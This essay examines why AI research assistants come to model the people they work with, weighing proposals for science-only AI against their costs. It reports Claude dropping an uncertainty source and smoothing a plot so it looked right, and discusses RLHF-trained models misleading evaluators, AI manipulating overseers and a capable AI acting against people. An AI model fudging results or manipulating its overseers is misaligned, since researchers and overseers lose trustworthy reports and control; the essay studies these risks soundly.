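# Why AI Research Assistants Come to Model the People They Work With

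## What a research assistant does and what it means to model a person

An AI research assistant is a system that carries out parts of scientific work for human researchers or alongside them, usually with a language model at its core. It may search the literature, propose hypotheses, write and run code, or draft the paper. Some of this work depends only on the subject under study, but some depends on what the researcher who gave the instruction wanted, what a reader will follow, or what a reviewer will accept. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, have debated since at least 2019 whether a scientific AI needs information about people at all, and some want more work on systems that do without it. The opposing argument is that a competent assistant will acquire models of people in the course of its research, and often a model of itself as well.

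### One project, from request to review

A project from early 2025 shows how the two sorts of work mix. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners that takes a broad theme and produces a finished machine-learning paper. The team gave the system only the theme of "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on negative results and unexpected findings at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Thousands of papers would fit that theme, and which of them would be welcome depends on the organisers.

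The system produced about twenty ideas, all on core machine-learning topics. The team wanted something more applied, so it changed the instructions to ask for work on finance, agriculture, public health and similar fields. The system produced about twenty more ideas, and people then picked three. The preference for applied work was the team's own and was not part of the workshop theme.

One of the three ideas concerned embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a neural network converts each symbol it reads. The system proposed penalising large changes between successive embeddings during training, hoping that the network would handle new combinations of familiar parts better. It could query a literature database to check whether the idea was new, since that depended on what other people had published. Whether the penalty worked was a fact about neural networks, independent of anyone's opinion.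 The system wrote the code, ran it on made-up arithmetic expressions, and found that the penalty gave no significant improvement and sometimes did harm.

Even in the experiments, the system checked whether a reader could understand the results as well as whether the code ran. It explored many versions of the code in parallel and marked a version "buggy" if it crashed. It also marked a version buggy if the code ran perfectly but the graph lacked a legend or had labels a reader would find unclear, because a second model that reads images inspected every figure.

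The write-up had to fit four pages and look like a workshop paper. The team chose the best manuscript from several runs of each idea and submitted three, unedited. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions might be machine-generated, but not which ones. They gave the embedding paper 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which was high enough for acceptance, and rejected the other two. Workshops typically accept 60 to 80 percent of submissions. The team then withdrew the paper, as it had agreed to do beforehand. The reviewers liked the clear account of why the penalty failed but wanted more intuition for why anyone would have expected it to work. When Yamada and colleagues checked the code, they found about 57 percent overlap between the training and test data, which could seriously undermine the results. Neither of the two reviews they reprint mentions this overlap.

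### The machinery in brief

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as systems that learn to generate text by modelling the probability of each new token given the tokens before it, $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$. A token is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers use an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it assigns higher probability to the text that actually comes next.

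Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model produces responses, each response receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can supply the score, for instance by checking whether a proof is valid or code passes its tests. In training from human feedback, people compare or grade responses, and developers commonly train a second model to predict their judgments and use its predictions as the scores.

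An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a script or searching a database, reads the result, and chooses the next action. The AI Scientist-v2 is a set of such agents.

### What research assistants do in late 2026

In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) sorts scientific AI by role: specialised systems for one narrow problem, assistants that respond to a researcher's requests, agents that break a large goal into tasks and pursue them, and robotic laboratories that run physical experiments. He considers the line between assistants and agents blurred, and the term "research assistant" covers both.

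In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced scientist several days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation was by then using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The company sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. High-level planning made up a minimal share. People still set the priorities and often step in. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

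Other groups give their agents more autonomy. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) presents a pipeline that runs from drafting the task to writing the report. Researchers using a development version had a paper accepted at the ALIFE 2026 conference. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 laboratories gave 936 agents access to a shared preprint server for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work, while the human operators supplied hardware, budgets and topics.

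Biology moves more slowly than mathematics because each test is slow and expensive, while checking a candidate solution in mathematics often costs almost nothing. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that laboratories have confirmed several AI findings but judges the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, to be "still often anecdotal". Zhang (2026), in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, reports two cases for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. A system called Biomni planned a gene insertion from start to finish, leaving only the bench work. Another, Kosmos, received a table of 30 million rows and at first ignored the column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. After a geneticist corrected it, the analysis revealed a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed.

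### What counts as a human model

A human model is information inside an AI system that lets it predict what people believe, want, understand, approve or do. The system must be able to use this information in what it produces. A hammer's handle carries information about the human hand, and a disk with a psychology textbook on it carries far more about people, but neither predicts anything. The system does not have to state its predictions. If an assistant reliably picks the explanation that a given reader will follow, it has information about that reader, even if no component of it contains the sentence "she has not studied calculus". The definition does not imply that the system has feelings or sympathy.

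The term "human model" comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019). It covers models that draw on expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, observed behaviour and approval, and models that imitate other parts of human thinking. The paper's example is an accurate predictor of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. The paper distinguishes these answers from what people would want on reflection. A system could predict approval perfectly and still contain little information about whether the approved outcome is good.

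A user model concerns the particular person the system is working for, and an evaluator model concerns whoever judges the output. The two can differ even when one person fills both roles. In *vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude, Anthropic's language model, through a particle physics calculation over two weeks in December 2025. In the abstract of the resulting paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder* (2026), he credits Claude with all the calculations and the manuscript. At one point he asked for a plot with an uncertainty band computed in the standard way. Claude dropped one source of uncertainty because it came out too large, then adjusted the curve to make it look smooth. Schwartz wanted the true band as a user, but as an evaluator he was at first taken in by the good-looking plot. He attributes such episodes to eagerness to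 please. That may be right, but a habit of producing curves that look like published ones would have had the same effect, and we can't tell from this one plot which explanation is correct.

A model of the scientific community is information about what researchers in a field already know, which conventions they follow and what they find interesting. When Schwartz used non-standard conventions, Claude kept reverting to the textbook ones, even after he had made it write his down. It had plenty of information about physicists in general but failed to act on what it had about Schwartz. An earlier version of Sakana's system had to score its own ideas from 1 to 10 for "interestingness", which only makes sense relative to a readership.

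Other models represent people in general. Jedlička's example is Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on data from more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts how people choose in logic problems, moral dilemmas and economic games, including tasks absent from its training, but it would not help with guessing what Schwartz wanted from a plot.

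Holding such information is different from using it to influence people. Jedlička treats the two separately, discussing Centaur first and then studies of persuasion. In one of those studies, GPT-4 out-argued human opponents when it had personal data about the participants. A teacher choosing an example a pupil will understand may draw on the same knowledge as a salesman choosing a fear a customer will act on. Influence can also arise when the system has no human model. If engineers repeatedly discard designs that look wrong to them and keep those that look right, they will drift towards designs that look right. Much of the safety case for leaving human models out rests on how easily a system that holds such information could use it to influence people.

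A human model can be accurate or poor, and it can cover one person or millions. Sakana's Automated Reviewer is an evaluator model built on purpose, and its accuracy has been measured. Yamada and colleagues gave a language model the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, another large conference, had it write five reviews of each paper and merge them into a verdict, and compared the verdicts with real decisions at ICLR. The Automated Reviewer reached 69 percent balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on accepted and on rejected papers, for which coin-flipping gives about 50 percent. Human reviewers reached 66 percent in a separate experiment at NeurIPS, where two committees judged the same papers. The errors were quite different, however. The model accepted 45 percent of the papers that the conference had rejected, against 17 percent for the human committees, so it has real information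 about how reviewers decide but less about why they reject papers.

### Hard cases

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself, with only the rules and the result of each game to go on. It looks like a plain case of a system without a human model. Yet it would predict the moves of professional players far better than chance, simply because professionals look for good moves and the program finds good moves. By the same reasoning a pocket calculator predicts what a careful accountant will write at the foot of a column. To keep calculators out, the definition needs a rider: the information has to improve predictions about people beyond what the facts of the subject already provide. Let $M$ be the internal state of the system, $H$ the facts about people and $D$ the facts of the subject. The quantity of interest is then the conditional mutual information

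$$I(M; H \mid D) = \mathcal{H}(H \mid D) - \mathcal{H}(H \mid D, M),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ stands for uncertainty. It measures how much $M$ still reduces uncertainty about people for someone who already has $D$. For a self-play Go program this is close to zero. A program that learned from human games would also contain the fashionable openings of the period and the mistakes people typically make, and that is a human model, if a narrow one.

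AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence, learned from structures that people had worked out in the laboratory. People chose which proteins to study, so the data bear some trace of their interests. Someone who mapped where AlphaFold does well and badly could probably reconstruct a little of what biologists have cared about. But AlphaFold does not use the trace that way, so, like the hammer, it does not model people.

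Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even an abstract task like puzzle solving contains information about whoever designed the puzzles. A student who gets 17/389 as the answer to a mathematics exam question has probably made a mistake, because examiners like tidy answers. A solver that learns to favour tidy answers has learned something about examiners. One could test for this by switching to randomly generated puzzles and seeing how much of the solver's skill disappears, since the lost skill relied on information about the designers. That information amounts to a small human model, though it contains nothing about what a user wants.

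A language model trained only on all published physics learns to predict what physicists write, including which steps they think need an argument, whose work they cite, and how firmly they state a claim when the evidence is thin. Qi (2026), in *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, argues that language models absorb experts' working habits from text, such as how to approach a problem and what to ask next, as well as their stated results. He also observes that papers leave out most of the failed attempts and practical tricks, so the picture has large gaps. Even with those gaps, the language model has learned a substantial model of a scientific community. The General Physics Transformer, which Jedlička also describes, was trained on physics too, but its data came from simulations of fluids, shock waves and heat flow rather than from physicists' writing, so it has next to no information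 about physicists.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument that useful research assistants come to model people runs as follows.

1. Useful help with research includes tasks whose success depends on people. Choosing among forty ideas for a workshop is such a task. Finding a proof that a program can check is not.
2. Doing those tasks well takes information about the people concerned. The claim is about doing them reliably, since a lucky guess takes no information.
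3. Training a system to do those tasks well puts that information into the system. It makes no difference whether the developers meant it to. Information that arrives as a by-product of human text or human ratings counts.
4. A science-only AI, meaning one that learns from mathematics, measurements or simulations and that its developers keep from learning about people, must therefore give up those tasks or pass them to someone else.

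The last of these follows from the other three. Kumar and Garrabrant, who favour more work on systems without human models, accept something close to it. They say that either a person or another system without a human model must turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that do not depend on people. In the workshop project, a person would have had to write down the exact hypothesis about embeddings, the data to use and the measure of success, and would have got back a table of numbers from which to write the paper.

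## The case for scientific AI that knows nothing of people or of itself

Since the mid-2010s, a few AI safety researchers have argued that it may be worth building AI that knows a lot about science and almost nothing about people, even though it would be unable to do some tasks. They expect such an AI to be easier to check and to do less harm if it goes wrong.

### Three proposals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the earliest of these proposals on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that understands material objects and technology extremely well but models minds only in ways its designers have approved in advance. Yudkowsky took the word "genie" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it for an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. "Behaviorist" alludes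 to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided talk of what goes on inside people's heads. Such an AI could still be powerful. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* mentions inventing and deploying nanotechnology.

The restriction also covers the minds of AI systems, including the genie's own. Yudkowsky hoped it would make the genie less able to deceive its programmers, which takes a good model of them, or to redesign itself to become more capable, which takes a good model of itself. He also wanted to keep the genie from reasoning in detail about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, whose imagined threats or offers might sway it.

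He sketched two ways to build one. A carefully designed genie might detect when a question was starting to involve somebody's mind and switch to simple, permitted models. Alternatively, the builders might use fixed algorithms that they understand, and never give the system much ability to model people. The first design would have to catch every case, including when it modelled things that people have partly affected, which is nearly everything on Earth. Human monitors could approve each new subject, but they would struggle if the genie requested one every second.

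In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Garrabrant, of MIRI, called for engineering research rather than proposing a particular machine. In 2019 nearly every concrete plan for safe AI relied on a human model, because the system was to learn human values, imitate human reasoning or win human approval. Most of the work that avoided human models was theory. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted developers to make human models less likely to arise by default, for instance by training systems in computer-generated worlds instead of on human text and video. They also wanted safety techniques that work without a human model, such as ways of measuring side effects or containing a system. They thought developers should decide early whether to model people, because it should be done either very well or not at all.

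A year later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) described a training recipe called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, then use transparency tools, which let people inspect a model's internal workings, to make sure that it was not reasoning about anything outside that "sandbox". Hubinger doubted that this would be enough, because a model that stayed within the sandbox might still create other models that did not. He suggested either preventing the model from running any internal search for ways to achieve an aim, or allowing only "myopic" searches, which compare an output with a fixed standard and ignore its consequences. He expected either to be easier in a system that did not model humans, because modelling an agent makes a system more likely to become agent-like.

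### The arithmetic of an audit

Kumar and Garrabrant ask the reader to imagine that engineers have built a very capable AI and want it to design a new city's transit system. The engineers test it on data from a made-up city and then on stranger made-up data. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting metrics and arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant ask whether the city should then start construction.

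Kumar and Garrabrant argue that if a system knows about transport and nothing about engineers, a design that looks good to engineers probably looks good because it is good. A system that also knows what engineers find convincing could instead produce a bad design that convinces them, which may be easier than producing a good one. They compare this to a student who studies old exam papers instead of the material, and whose marks rise while becoming a less and less reliable measure of what the student knows. They want an independent audit, meaning a check by a judgment that the output was not fitted to please.

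Invented numbers make the argument easier to inspect. Suppose that 10 percent of a system's designs are good, that 90 percent of the good ones look good to the engineers, and that 10 percent of the bad ones do too. Out of 1,000 designs, 100 are good, and 90 of those look good. The other 900 are bad, and 90 of those look good as well. A good-looking design therefore has an even chance of being good. In general, let $g$ be the share of designs that are good, $t$ the chance that a good design looks good, and $f$ the chance that a bad one does. Then

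$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{looks good}) = \frac{g\,t}{g\,t + (1-g)\,f}.$$

Now suppose the system has learned what looks good to the engineers, so that 95 percent of its good designs and 80 percent of its bad ones impress them. Out of 1,000 designs, 95 good ones and 720 bad ones would impress them. The chance that an impressive design is good falls to about 12 percent, barely above the 10 percent the engineers could have assumed without looking.

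But a system with knowledge about people may also design better transit, because it can estimate where they want to go and how far they will walk. If that knowledge raises the share of good designs to 60 percent, a design that looks good is good about 64 percent of the time, and the city is better off than with a system without it.

| What the system knows | Designs that are good | Good designs that look good | Bad designs that look good | Good-looking designs that are good |
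|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport only | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Transport, and what looks good | 10% | 95% | 80% | 12% |
| Transport, what looks good, and what people need | 60% | 95% | 80% | 64% |
| The same, but its bad designs are no more convincing | 60% | 95% | 10% | 93% |

So the argument depends on how much an AI's knowledge of people raises the share of good designs and how much more convincing it makes the bad ones. Kumar and Garrabrant give reasons to worry about the second effect but estimate neither. If 95 percent of good designs and 80 percent of bad ones look good, the share of good designs would have to rise from 10 to about 46 percent to restore an even chance that a design that looks good is good. That could happen for a transit system, whose purpose is to serve people. The case for ignorance is much better for a program that predicts protein shapes, because it is hard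 to see how knowing about people could help that much there.

Looking at a design also adds much less to the engineers' confidence with the knowledgeable system, raising it from 60 percent to 64 rather than from 10 percent to 50 as with the ignorant one. Nearly all their confidence now rests on the belief that the system usually produces good designs, and they can't get that belief by looking at more designs. They need some other check, such as a trial line with real passengers. Suppose the system has no chance to prepare for a test that passes 90 percent of good designs and 10 percent of bad ones. In the 12 percent case, passing this test would bring the figure back up to about 54 percent.

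*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares language models before and after training from human feedback. Human approval ($f$ in the table) rose by 9.4 percentage points in one question-answering setup, 6.0 in another and 14.3 in programming, while correctness ($g$) barely rose. People also accepted substantially more of the wrong outputs.

This experiment did not test a system without a human model, though, because both versions had learned from human text and already had plenty of information about people. Training changed what the model was rewarded for. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model was correct more often and misled people far less often when it was wrong. Information about people seems to cause much of its harm when training rewards approval. That is encouraging for anyone who can measure correctness, but nobody can measure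 it for a new city's transit system until the trains run.

Leaving out human models would not make the audit fully independent either, because engineers who discard whatever looks wrong still select for what looks right. Suppose engineers audit equal numbers of the systems in the first two rows of the table once each and discard those that fail. Systems in the first row pass 18 percent of the time and those in the second, whose bad designs are convincing, pass 81.5 percent of the time, so about 82 percent of the survivors come from the second row. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this but consider it the lesser problem, because engineers reject a system only occasionally, while a system that models people can fit its output to them every time it searches for a design.

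Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, has objected that auditing fits poorly with a system that has no human model. If the audit checks whether a design matches what people want, then a system that consistently passes must have some information about what people want. Transit is an easy case because travel time and reliability are good measures that don't refer to anyone's opinion. Somebody still has to choose those measures, and many human purposes have no comparable set.

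### Which thoughts an overseer can recognise

The worry about audits extends to things a system might do that nobody planned to audit, such as breaking into a secure computer, hiding its activity or manipulating the staff. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a good psychological model helps with all of these, because the system can predict which mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will respond to its actions. They describe human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a system which models people accurately differs little from one that uses the model to manipulate them.

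One reader found this close to magical thinking. A police analyst might fit a simple statistical model to predict which crimes will ever be solved, so that detectives can spend their time on those. That model is plainly not a short step from a machine that plans perfect crimes, so the size of the step must depend on how rich the model is and what else the system can do.

Garrabrant later changed his account of what "close" should mean. In a long conversation with Shah about human models in February 2021, he explained that he was now thinking of an overseer who watches a system's internal workings and has to tell whether it is modelling people or manipulating them. He had previously been thinking mainly of a system that slips from modelling people into manipulating them.

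He argued that an exact line between good and bad thinking is hard to draw, but that it is enough to have a line with all the bad thinking on one side and enough good thinking on the other to be useful. "Think about transistors and scanners, and never about people" might be such a line, because the subjects are so different that a crude inspection tool could tell them apart. The overseer has a much harder job once a system is allowed to think about people. A system looking for the explanation that will help a scientist understand an error uses the same facts about her, and makes nearly the same predictions, as a system looking for the explanation that will stop her asking about it.

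Garrabrant guessed that twenty years of serious effort might produce tools that distinguish superintelligent thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. He saw no hope of tools that could distinguish a system trying to manipulate its overseer from one helping legitimately. Shah was much more optimistic about oversight in general but agreed that it gets harder as the desired behaviour gets closer to manipulation. This difficulty seems to be the best reason for leaving people out, since it holds even if most thinking about people is harmless. But the whole case then depends on inspection tools that can at least identify what subject a system is thinking about.

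Garrabrant admitted that the line has a weak spot. A system with no information about human beings might still reason about agents in general, and then try to outwit whoever was running it without knowing what sort of creature that was. He thought such reasoning less frightening than reasoning about people, but still frightening. If powerful science turns out to require reasoning about agents in general, a ban on thinking about people would still permit this danger.

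Yudkowsky raises a related worry about explanations in a passage of his fiction, which Udell (2022) reposted in *Dath Ilan's Views on Stopgap Corrigibility*. In it, an imaginary civilisation lists principles for an AI that it would build only in an emergency. One principle is that the AI should work in concepts close to its operators' own, so that they can read its plans by looking inside it. Otherwise it would have to explain a plan that no human can follow, by choosing words that put the operators' brains into a state that counts as "understanding". Those words could make the operators feel that they understood the plan when they didn't.

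### When the programmers make a mistake

Programmers can make mistakes when implementing even a correct theory of safe AI. Kumar and Garrabrant consider all the programs, slightly different from the intended one, that its builders might produce by accident. Ideally, all of these would be safe too. A bug changes how a system's behaviour depends on what it knows, so if the system knows a lot about what people want, a bug can make its behaviour depend on those wants in an unintended way.

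Their toy example is a reversed sign, which makes a system minimize what it was meant to maximize. This would be far worse in a system whose objective is human happiness than in one whose objective is solving puzzles, which would just leave a lot of puzzles unsolved.

OpenAI had a small accident of this kind in 2019 while training GPT-2, an early language model, with human ratings. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. That would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the penalty for straying from natural language, so the text stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. A random error would have made the model useless, but this one trained it to write exactly what the raters had been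 told to mark down, because their ratings had supplied the information about which text that was.

Poor security could have a similar effect. If an AI cares about people, someone can coerce it by threatening them. Shah didn't find this persuasive, because such threats work only against a system that has the right values, and he would much rather have that system than one that doesn't care about people.

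The argument from bugs is about how bad the worst failures would be. It gives no reason to think failures would be rarer. A system that knew nothing about people could still do something that killed them.

### Models that turn into minds

Two further reasons assume that a detailed enough model of a person might share important properties with the person. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of beings inside a computation "mind crime". If an AI predicted a patient's reaction to pain by running something that felt pain, the prediction itself would do harm. Nobody knows how detailed a model would have to be to cause such harm. Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that modelling people makes the harm more likely, because people are the one case where everybody agrees that the original matters morally.

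According to Arbital, the main thing a defence would need is a "nonperson predicate", a test that reliably recognises computations which are not persons. The test must have no loopholes but still pass enough harmless computations for the AI to do its work. Nobody has such a test. The imaginary civilisation in the passage Udell reposted goes further and requires that the emergency AI itself have no conscious experience, on the moral ground that its builders would rather not create a child merely to use it for a task.

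The remaining reason is that people are agents, meaning that they choose actions for the sake of their results. One way to predict an agent's actions is to search for whatever best achieves its goals, and the options searched may include agents with other goals. A system built to predict human preferences might therefore end up with a part that pursues its own aims. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this risk only slightly. Neither reason adds much to the case for keeping today's research assistants ignorant of people, though mind crime would matter a great deal if it were possible.

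### What anyone would do with such a system

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is unclear how a system that can prove any theorem or manufacture anything atom by atom would lead to a better future. The system has no information about which theorems or objects are worth having, and giving a few people enormous technical power doesn't guarantee that it will serve anyone's values, even their own. Developers could specify exactly what the system should do, but written objectives are fragile and usually leave out something people care about. This is partly why developers turned to learning from people.

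Shah objects that keeping facts about what people want out of a system limits how useful it can be. Each yes-or-no fact of this kind halves the system's possible behaviours, so picking one behaviour out of a million takes about twenty of them. On this view, the most useful systems will be those that obtain and correctly use the most facts, and a system with a great many of them understands people very well.

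That objection seems right for an assistant that has to handle whatever a scientist asks next. It is less damaging for narrow work, where a person can turn each request into a well-specified problem, though doing so for thousands of requests takes a lot of effort.

Information about people may also get in unintentionally. People use transit systems, so even the statement of a transit problem contains some information about them. One critic suggested that every practical concept is implicitly human, with quantum field theory as a possible exception. The reply was that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, such as a system that can manipulate its operators, rather than to achieve purity for its own sake, and that a little information about commuters doesn't create such a hazard.

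The critic's better point was that if developers reduce the total amount of human modelling, what remains may be harder to recognise. That would be a serious problem for Garrabrant's later argument, because his overseer has to recognise thoughts about people to forbid them.

Making a system capable without letting it learn from people is a separate difficulty. It would have to learn to reason some other way, and Shah thought this would require something like evolution, a huge search with no teacher. Learning from people looked so much easier to him that he expected it to prevail in most cases. Garrabrant agreed that the search would be dangerous too, since the resulting system might think in ways nobody could follow. Process feedback could make its reasoning more familiar, but would also give it information about people. Garrabrant declined to say which danger was greater and wanted people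 to study both.

In the conversation, Garrabrant's case rested on three claims. It may be possible to build an AI that does advanced science without modeling humans, such an AI may be safer, and its science may be enough to get humanity through the dangerous period. He thought the chance that all three were true was high enough to deserve a lot of attention, though he didn't think it likely. Shah was somewhat more doubtful about each. He cited AlphaFold as proof that the first claim holds for some problems, but he would have bet against it holding for a system that reasons well across all of science.

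Shah and Garrabrant disagreed more about the alternatives. Shah thought ordinary safety work, with human models and good oversight, would probably succeed, and was more than a hundred times as likely to work as Garrabrant's approach. Garrabrant thought everyone's plans were poor, so an unexplored one appealed to him.

### Safety research and greater capability

Hubinger raises an objection that applies to only one of his eleven proposals, STEM AI. Many people hope that the first very capable AI will help make the next one safe. Aligning AI with human wishes involves thinking about humans, which STEM AI must not do. STEM AI could therefore speed up technology, including the technology for building more powerful AI, without helping to make that AI safe.

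His partial answer is that STEM AI could concentrate on science that might help indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), though he calls it quite unclear whether this would work. Garrabrant has suggested a similar plan, which he called silly. A science-only AI would find out how to turn Jupiter into a computer and how to scan brains. People would then use the computer to run a vast number of simulated humans who consult one another on hard questions. Human judgment would enter only at the end, and would come from actual human brains instead of a machine's model of them. Garrabrant offered this as proof that such a plan could exist, and admitted that he had none he thought likely to work.

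Hubinger also considered the possibility that people mainly want something other than safety research from AI. He thought an AI that solved purely technical problems like protein folding and nanotechnology might cure major illnesses and bring greater economic benefits than any other form of advanced AI. If those benefits are the goal, STEM AI might be enough.

Shah's objection about scale is harder to answer. He accepted that a science-only AI would be the safer choice while it was only somewhat more capable than people, because a system needs to predict its operators to betray them successfully, and this one can't. But a vastly more capable version with goals of some kind would probably seek more resources, and to get them it would study the world outside its problem set, including people. It could learn about them very quickly and then act against them. Its ignorance would no longer protect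 anyone, and nobody would have trained it to care what people want.

Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to rely on such systems forever. AI will have to deal with human values eventually, and a science-only AI would give people time to learn how to do that safely. Shah didn't mind postponing the problem. But the reply limits what the proposals can offer. Ignorance of people protects best when a system is capable enough to do valuable science but not capable enough to find out about people for itself, and nobody knows how wide that range of capability is.

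### Whether anyone would accept the loss

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, commented on Arbital's page about the behaviorist genie. He could imagine the concept becoming relevant one day, but thought this too improbable to spend time on while there was anything urgent to do.

One of his reasons was that hardly anybody would take such a "massive efficacy hit" for safety. Developers who kept their systems ignorant of people would fall behind those who didn't. The idea would require a very well-coordinated world, or a very well-coordinated group in control of it, and every other reasonable approach to controlling AI would have to have failed. His forecast about developers has held up for general research assistants, which are language models trained on human text. Narrow programs such as AlphaFold have also done well, but their makers left out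 knowledge of people because the problem didn't require it, and the programs were no less effective without it.

Christiano also doubted that the restriction would make AI much easier to control. He found it hard to imagine a system that its developers could more or less control until it started thinking about people. If thinking about people were enough to make a system dangerous, he thought, something must be deeply wrong with it, and that flaw would probably cause trouble some other way.

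Arbital concedes that a behaviorist genie would still need solutions to most of the problems of controlling a genie. But the same fault can do less harm in a machine that can't predict its operators, because the machine has fewer ways to hide it. Another reader of *Thoughts on Human Models* defended work on such safety measures with a small calculation. Suppose there are three measures, each works 60 percent of the time in an accident, and any one of them is enough. If they fail independently, people are safe 94 percent of the time, because $1 - 0.4^3 = 0.936$. If they always fail together, people are safe only 60 percent of the time. A measure that doesn't rely on the system understanding human wishes may well fail at different times from one that does. It may not be fully independent, though, because Garrabrant's version relies on the same kind of inspection tools that developers would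 use to oversee a system that does model people.

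## Working out what a researcher wants

Researchers rarely write down everything they want. An instruction such as "clean up the outliers" fits several goals, and an assistant can't tell from the words alone which one to pursue. Underspecified requests like this are the simplest test of the claim that an assistant must model researchers to help them. If it can handle these requests without information about the researcher, the case for modeling people is much weaker.

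### What requests leave out

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, examined two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature in many steps and writes a long report with citations. In 203 cases, a researcher saw an answer and then reworded the question. In 176 of these, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. The missing information included the scope (such as the period, place or population) in 45 percent of the 176 cases, a precise technical term in 37 percent, and a preference, such as the criteria for a comparison, in 33 percent.

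The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks, gave both versions to three agents, and had a language model grade every answer against the complete question. Scores fell in most settings when the scope or the technical terms were missing. Missing preferences mattered less, and the drop was often too small to distinguish from chance. The citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so an agent could produce a well-referenced report on a question the researcher hadn't meant to ask.

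The agents' search queries suggest how this happened. When details were missing, the queries contained fewer of the user's words and more terms that came from neither the question nor the documents the agents had found. The agents were apparently filling the gaps from their training, which amounts to guessing at a typical request.

People can't always prevent this by taking more care. A newcomer to a field often asks a question because she doesn't know the right term or which populations differ, so she can't include either in it.

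Even a precise question leaves much of the analysis open. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes studies in which many human teams tested the same hypothesis on the same data. In one, 29 teams given a soccer dataset disagreed about the size of an effect and whether it was statistically significant. In another, on social policy, 73 teams disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), each AI analyst received a dataset, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, but the analysts still chose different numbers of control variables, different regression methods and different ways of calculating the standard error. Knowing the researcher wouldn't improve the choices that are only a matter of better or worse statistics, but other choices depend on what the study is for, which the dataset doesn't contain.

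### One request with three meanings

Suppose a hydrologist has a year of river gauge readings and tells an assistant to clean up the outliers. She may want it to remove readings from faulty sensors, remove every extreme reading, or only flag the extreme ones for her to check. From experience with similar requests, the assistant gives these goals probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Then it finds the line "keep the rare events" in her project notes.

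By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal $g$ after seeing evidence $e$ is

$$P(g \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(e \mid g')\,P(g')}.$$

The likelihood, $P(e \mid g)$, is the chance that someone with goal $g$ would have written that note. Someone who wants only the faulty readings removed might well write it, because real floods also produce extreme readings, but someone who wants every extreme reading removed almost certainly wouldn't.

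| Goal | Probability before the note | Chance of writing the note | Product | Probability after the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove sensor faults | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.87 |
| Remove all extreme readings | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| Only flag them | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.345, and dividing each by that total gives the last column.

Whether the assistant should act or ask depends on the stakes. Suppose a right guess is worth +1, a wrong one is worth −1, and asking a question subtracts 0.3 for the researcher's time and patience. Acting on a goal with probability $p$ is then worth $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ on average. If she answers clearly, the assistant takes the right action, so asking is worth $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. The assistant should therefore act when $p$ is above 0.85 and ask when it is below. Before it reads the note, its best guess is worth only 0.2,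 so it should ask. Afterwards the best guess is worth about 0.74, so it should go ahead.

The margin is thin. If the assistant is about to overwrite the only copy of the data, a wrong guess might cost 5 instead of 1. Acting is then worth about 0.22 even after the note, and the assistant should ask. (It could also make a copy first, which is better than either.)

The likelihoods are predictions of what the researcher would write under each possible goal, so they are a small model of a person and contain no hydrology. Suppose her laboratory pastes "keep the rare events" into every project file. The note is then equally likely under all three goals, so it doesn't change the probabilities, and the assistant should still ask which goal she has. Knowledge of rivers or sensors wouldn't reveal the laboratory's habit, so the assistant needs to know something about the people who wrote the file.

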